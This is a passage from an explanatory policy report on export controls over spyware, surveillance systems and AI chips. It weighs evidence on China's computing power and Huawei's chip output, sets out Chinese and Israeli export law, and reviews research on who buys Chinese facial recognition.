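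It can be hard to establish even which government licensed which exports. In 2019 Novalpina Capital, then NSO's owner, said that the company had received export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, but both governments denied it. Later Bulgarian records show licences for exports to NSO in Israel. Bulgaria's denial could still be accurate if the licences went to Circles and NSO was only the customer.

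Secrecy keeps cases from starting, because victims and journalists seldom know that a licence exists, and officials can cite trade secrets or national security to avoid releasing it. Investigations may be secret as well. British customs officials refused to tell Privacy International whether they were looking into Gamma's exports, and in 2014 the High Court ruled that this blanket refusal was unlawful. Most of the cases above began with a leak, a journalist or a researcher who examined an infected device, and none is known to have begun with a routine check by a licensing office.

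Once a case starts, investigators have to show what the exporter knew. They could do so in the Computerlinks case, and the FinFisher prosecutors hope to do so using the allegedly false customer. A careful company can make this much harder by having the buyer sign a promise to obey the law and then asking nothing more. The promise is easy for the buyer to give, and the seller can later show it to a judge.

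Spyware is also technically hard to police because it can leave a country over the internet without passing a customs officer. Bromley and Maletta note that smaller states may lack the digital forensics skills to trace such transfers. Some suppliers appear to keep the software on their own servers and give customers access through a network, much as cloud companies rent out chips. Member states have not yet agreed on whether such access is an export. If a government decides that it isn't, a supplier there can sell the service to a foreign police force without applying for a licence.

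## Whether the controls limit what authoritarian governments can obtain

American export controls have left China with less AI computing power than its companies want, though its laboratories still build strong models. Few companies can make the best AI chips, and those that can depend on American technology. The controls have done much less to keep surveillance systems from authoritarian governments, because many companies can supply facial recognition camera networks and some of the largest suppliers are Chinese.

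The evidence on chips is mostly about China. The Gulf monarchies have obtained large numbers of advanced chips with Washington's approval.

### China's computing power

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the American research group Epoch AI. China's share includes chips it makes itself. The estimates are based on customs records, which show where chips went, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents doesn't count towards China's share.

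The controls explain only part of this gap, because American companies also spend much more. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford's AI Index (summarised in The Next Web, 2026). But Chinese companies would clearly buy more chips if they could. Exporters applied to sell them 3.4 million chips in the months after President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200.

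Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what China can build with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the centre has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Smuggling has reduced the effect of the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

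### How much Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The difference in computing power is much larger, because Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), Huawei's projected output for the year equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the estimated range.

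The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States brought under control in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates where the memory for Huawei's 1.5 million chips comes from:

| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | A slower kind that is easier to obtain |
| 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
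| 80,000 | Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only about one chip in six would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Huawei appears to have designed one version of the Ascend 950 around slower memory, which is good evidence of a real shortage. The exact mix is less certain because the researchers had to infer it from press reports and a teardown.

The controls on chipmaking machines also limit Huawei. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography equipment and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. The researchers expect that gap to last until at least 2030.

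### Nvidia's falling share

Figures from the market research company IDC seem to show otherwise, because they count the chips sold in China, not how powerful each one is. The 2025 figures below come from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, and the 2026 figures from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
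|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million chips, 55% | 678,000 chips, 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 chips, about 20% | 572,000 chips, 28% |

These shares imply total sales of about 4 million chips in 2025 and 2 million in the first half of 2026. Unit sales in China were therefore roughly flat while the rest of the world was buying more. Chinese manufacturers were mostly replacing sales that Nvidia had lost, often with weaker chips.

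IDC did not say which models made up Nvidia's 34% share of China's data-center AI chip market, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The head of BIS said in July that very few H200s had reached China, so most of the 678,000 chips were probably something else, such as weaker models or smuggled chips.

Li reported in July 2026 that domestic chips had more than half of China's AI chip market, but that Nvidia still led in training the strongest models (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

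### What Chinese laboratories can still do

Z.AI, a Beijing developer, planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 and missed the date. Its rival Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Both accounts come from unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

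The Z.AI delay is weak evidence for the chip controls. One of the sources blamed it partly on new American safeguards against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. The November rule on rented computing had been in force for only a week. It could push the release into 2027, but that is a forecast, as is Moonshot's estimate. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

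Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters without American chips, using more than 50,000 domestic ones. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) checked the claim against the model's design and found it technically feasible. Only about 48 billion of the parameters are active at a time, so the training would have taken roughly 10^25 operations, or about 33 days on that cluster. The model performs well below the best American ones.

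According to the same analysis, it takes about three to five Huawei chips to match one Nvidia GB300 when running a finished model, and eight to ten when training a large one. A Chinese company could therefore train something like Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 50,000 new Huawei chips in about seven weeks, compared with five days on the same number of GB300s. The final training run is only a small part of the work. A laboratory first needs to try out many smaller versions, and a shortage of chips probably hurts most at that stage.

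DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the Huawei chips could serve most of DeepSeek's users. But DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to save their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs, which suggests that Huawei's cannot yet fully replace them.

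### The case for the chip controls

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power limits how good China's models can become and how widely China can use them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's numbers are consistent with this estimate, as three million H200s would have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

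The same article also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. Huawei is very unlikely to achieve even that by 2027, so the article's conclusion still holds, but the gap is smaller than the article implies.

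Supporters also want to keep American chips from the Chinese military. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that she had never met an American of either party who wanted that military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The controls are less suited to this aim because a weapons laboratory or an intelligence unit may need only a few hundred chips, and smugglers have moved far more than that. Either could also download an open model. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's Llama for military use. The controls can still make it harder for the Chinese military to use AI on a very large scale.

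### Nvidia's case against them

Nvidia argues that the controls give a large market to Chinese competitors, who use the money to improve. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). He told the Senate in a written statement that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Developers who learn to write software for Nvidia's chips tend to keep buying them, and each Chinese company that switches to Huawei helps improve Huawei's software.

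There is some evidence that the controls encourage Chinese buyers to fund domestic suppliers. Shares in CXMT, the Chinese company trying to make the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei lacks, rose nearly 500% on the day the company went public in 2026. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT. Memory was scarce worldwide, so CXMT would have attracted customers anyway, but Chinese buyers who can't rely on foreign suppliers have an extra reason to fund a domestic one.

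When Washington relaxed the controls, Beijing held back imports of the H200 and told companies to buy Chinese chips, which weakens Nvidia's argument. Nvidia can reply that China had learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers. But China was already trying to make its own advanced chips before 2022, and selling it more Nvidia chips might not have changed that.

Several observations would fit whether the controls were working or failing. Huawei's market share is growing, as Nvidia predicted, but a domestic company would also gain share if the controls worked and left China short of chips. Efficient Chinese models could mean that the controls have failed, or that shortages forced engineers to economise. The small gap between the best American and Chinese models, which The Next Web puts at under three percentage points in Stanford's index, is also ambiguous because the Chinese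 models owe part of their quality to distillation and rented American chips.

Total computing power is a better test, and for now it supports the case for the controls. If Nvidia is right about the long run, Huawei should start catching up once Chinese factories make enough memory. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up by 2030, because Nvidia is improving too.

### What Chinese law requires of exporters

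For surveillance technology, the most important export law may be China's, because Western governments have little control over a Chinese system that contains few or no Western parts. China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. It covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, and the Commerce Ministry licenses the dual-use ones. When officials review an application, they have to consider:

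- China's national security and interests, and its international obligations;
- the type of export and how sensitive the item is;
- the destination, the end user and the end use;
- the exporter's record, and any other factors.

Repression in the buyer's country is not on this list. Officials could consider it under "end use" or "other factors", but nothing requires them to. The law's catch-all for unlisted items covers threats to China's security and interests, weapons of mass destruction, and terrorism. It does not cover a sale to a police force that wants to identify protesters, unless the sale threatens China's interests.

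The State Council's Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Items, in force since 1 December 2024, brought together the rules for different dual-use items, tightened checks on end users, and created a watch list for foreign buyers who don't cooperate with those checks. They don't require officials to assess human rights either.

China restricts end uses when it sees a reason to. In 2023 it banned exports of unlisted civilian drones if the exporter knew they were for military use. It could write a similar rule for facial recognition but has shown no sign of wanting to.

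### Israel's system

Israel is the other major supplier outside the American and European systems, mainly of spyware and phone-hacking tools. Under its Defense Export Control Law of 2007, a company generally needs one licence from the Defence Ministry to market a controlled product abroad and another to export it. The law's stated reasons for these controls are national security, foreign relations, international obligations and other vital state interests. It does not list human rights separately, although officials say they take human rights into account.

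Outsiders can rarely check whether export controls limit what authoritarian governments can obtain. In 2020 a Tel Aviv court rejected a request backed by Amnesty International to cancel NSO's export licence, and accepted the Israeli defence ministry's assurance that it reviewed applications carefully.

Foreign pressure had an effect on Israel's export controls. In November 2021, weeks after the United States put NSO on the Entity List, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel's defense ministry had cut the number of countries eligible to buy Israeli cyber tools from 102 to 37. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Morocco were among those removed. The next month the ministry required buyers to declare that they would use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime. The shorter list was probably the more important change, but the ministry can put a country back on it without telling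 the public.

### Who buys facial recognition from China

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the best-known study of this trade. Its database covers 1,636 AI export deals with buyers in 136 countries between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies had 201 facial recognition deals and American companies had 128.

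The economists also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than established democracies to import facial recognition from China. The same pattern did not appear in AI imports from the United States or in China's exports of other advanced technologies, which makes it less likely that autocracies simply buy more from China in general. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had domestic unrest.

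Imports of the technology coincided with a decline in these countries' political institutions, but the study does not show that the technology caused the decline. A government that is becoming more repressive may both weaken its courts and buy cameras. The database also includes only deals that became public, and a small pilot can count as much as a national system.

Better evidence on whether facial recognition suppresses protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and colleagues found that local police bought more of the technology after unrest. They also found that good weather increased protest less in places that had already bought more of it, which suggests that it helps suppress protest. The result may not hold in countries with weaker police forces.

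Research on Huawei's foreign projects partly supports the concern about exports. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found that the company's technology transfers were associated with more digital repression in autocracies but not in democracies.

In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. An authoritarian government can inherit surveillance systems from an elected one. Yangon had about 3,000 cameras before the 2021 coup, according to Fulcrum, and the generals took them over from the elected government. A licensing officer who considered only the government in power would have missed that risk.

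### Parts, updates and reputation

Western governments have some influence over Chinese surveillance systems because some contain Western components. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) found that Pakistan first used equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine for its internet firewall, then replaced it in 2023 with a system from Geedge, the Chinese company behind Myanmar's firewall. The newer system still included hardware from the American company Niagara Networks and software from the French company Thales.

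A government could restrict such parts, but they are often ordinary networking products with many substitutes. Hikvision's growth after 2019 suggests that a large Chinese manufacturer can replace most of them. Controls on parts are more promising where a system needs advanced AI chips, for example to analyse video from a whole country at once, but most police systems need far less computing power.

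Suppliers have more influence over products that need regular updates. Phone-hacking tools rely on flaws that Apple and Google keep fixing, so a tool gradually stops working on new phones if its maker stops updating it. In February 2025 the Israeli company Cellebrite cut off some customers in Serbia after Amnesty reported that the authorities had used its tools on journalists and activists. Equipment that works without the supplier is harder to withdraw. Cellebrite said in 2021 that it would stop selling to Russia, but Haaretz reported in 2022 that Russian investigators were still using its products. Without updates, those products would work less well on newer phones but would still work on many older ones.

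Damage to their reputations hurt Sandvine and NSO, but it matters less to a company like Geedge, whose customers want censorship.

### Does a refusal prevent abuse?

After Sandvine left Pakistan, the government soon had a more capable firewall from China. American export controls did not cause this change of supplier, since BIS listed Sandvine only in 2024, but a refused licence could have had the same result.

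Even when a replacement exists, a refusal may force the buyer to wait, pay more or retrain its staff, and a delay of a few months could matter during a wave of protests. A refusal also keeps a Western company from helping with the abuse, as Telenor's departure from Myanmar did.

No study appears to have tracked refused buyers to find out how many failed to obtain the technology elsewhere. Such a study would need licensing records, which are mostly secret, and governments rarely disclose failed attempts to buy spyware.
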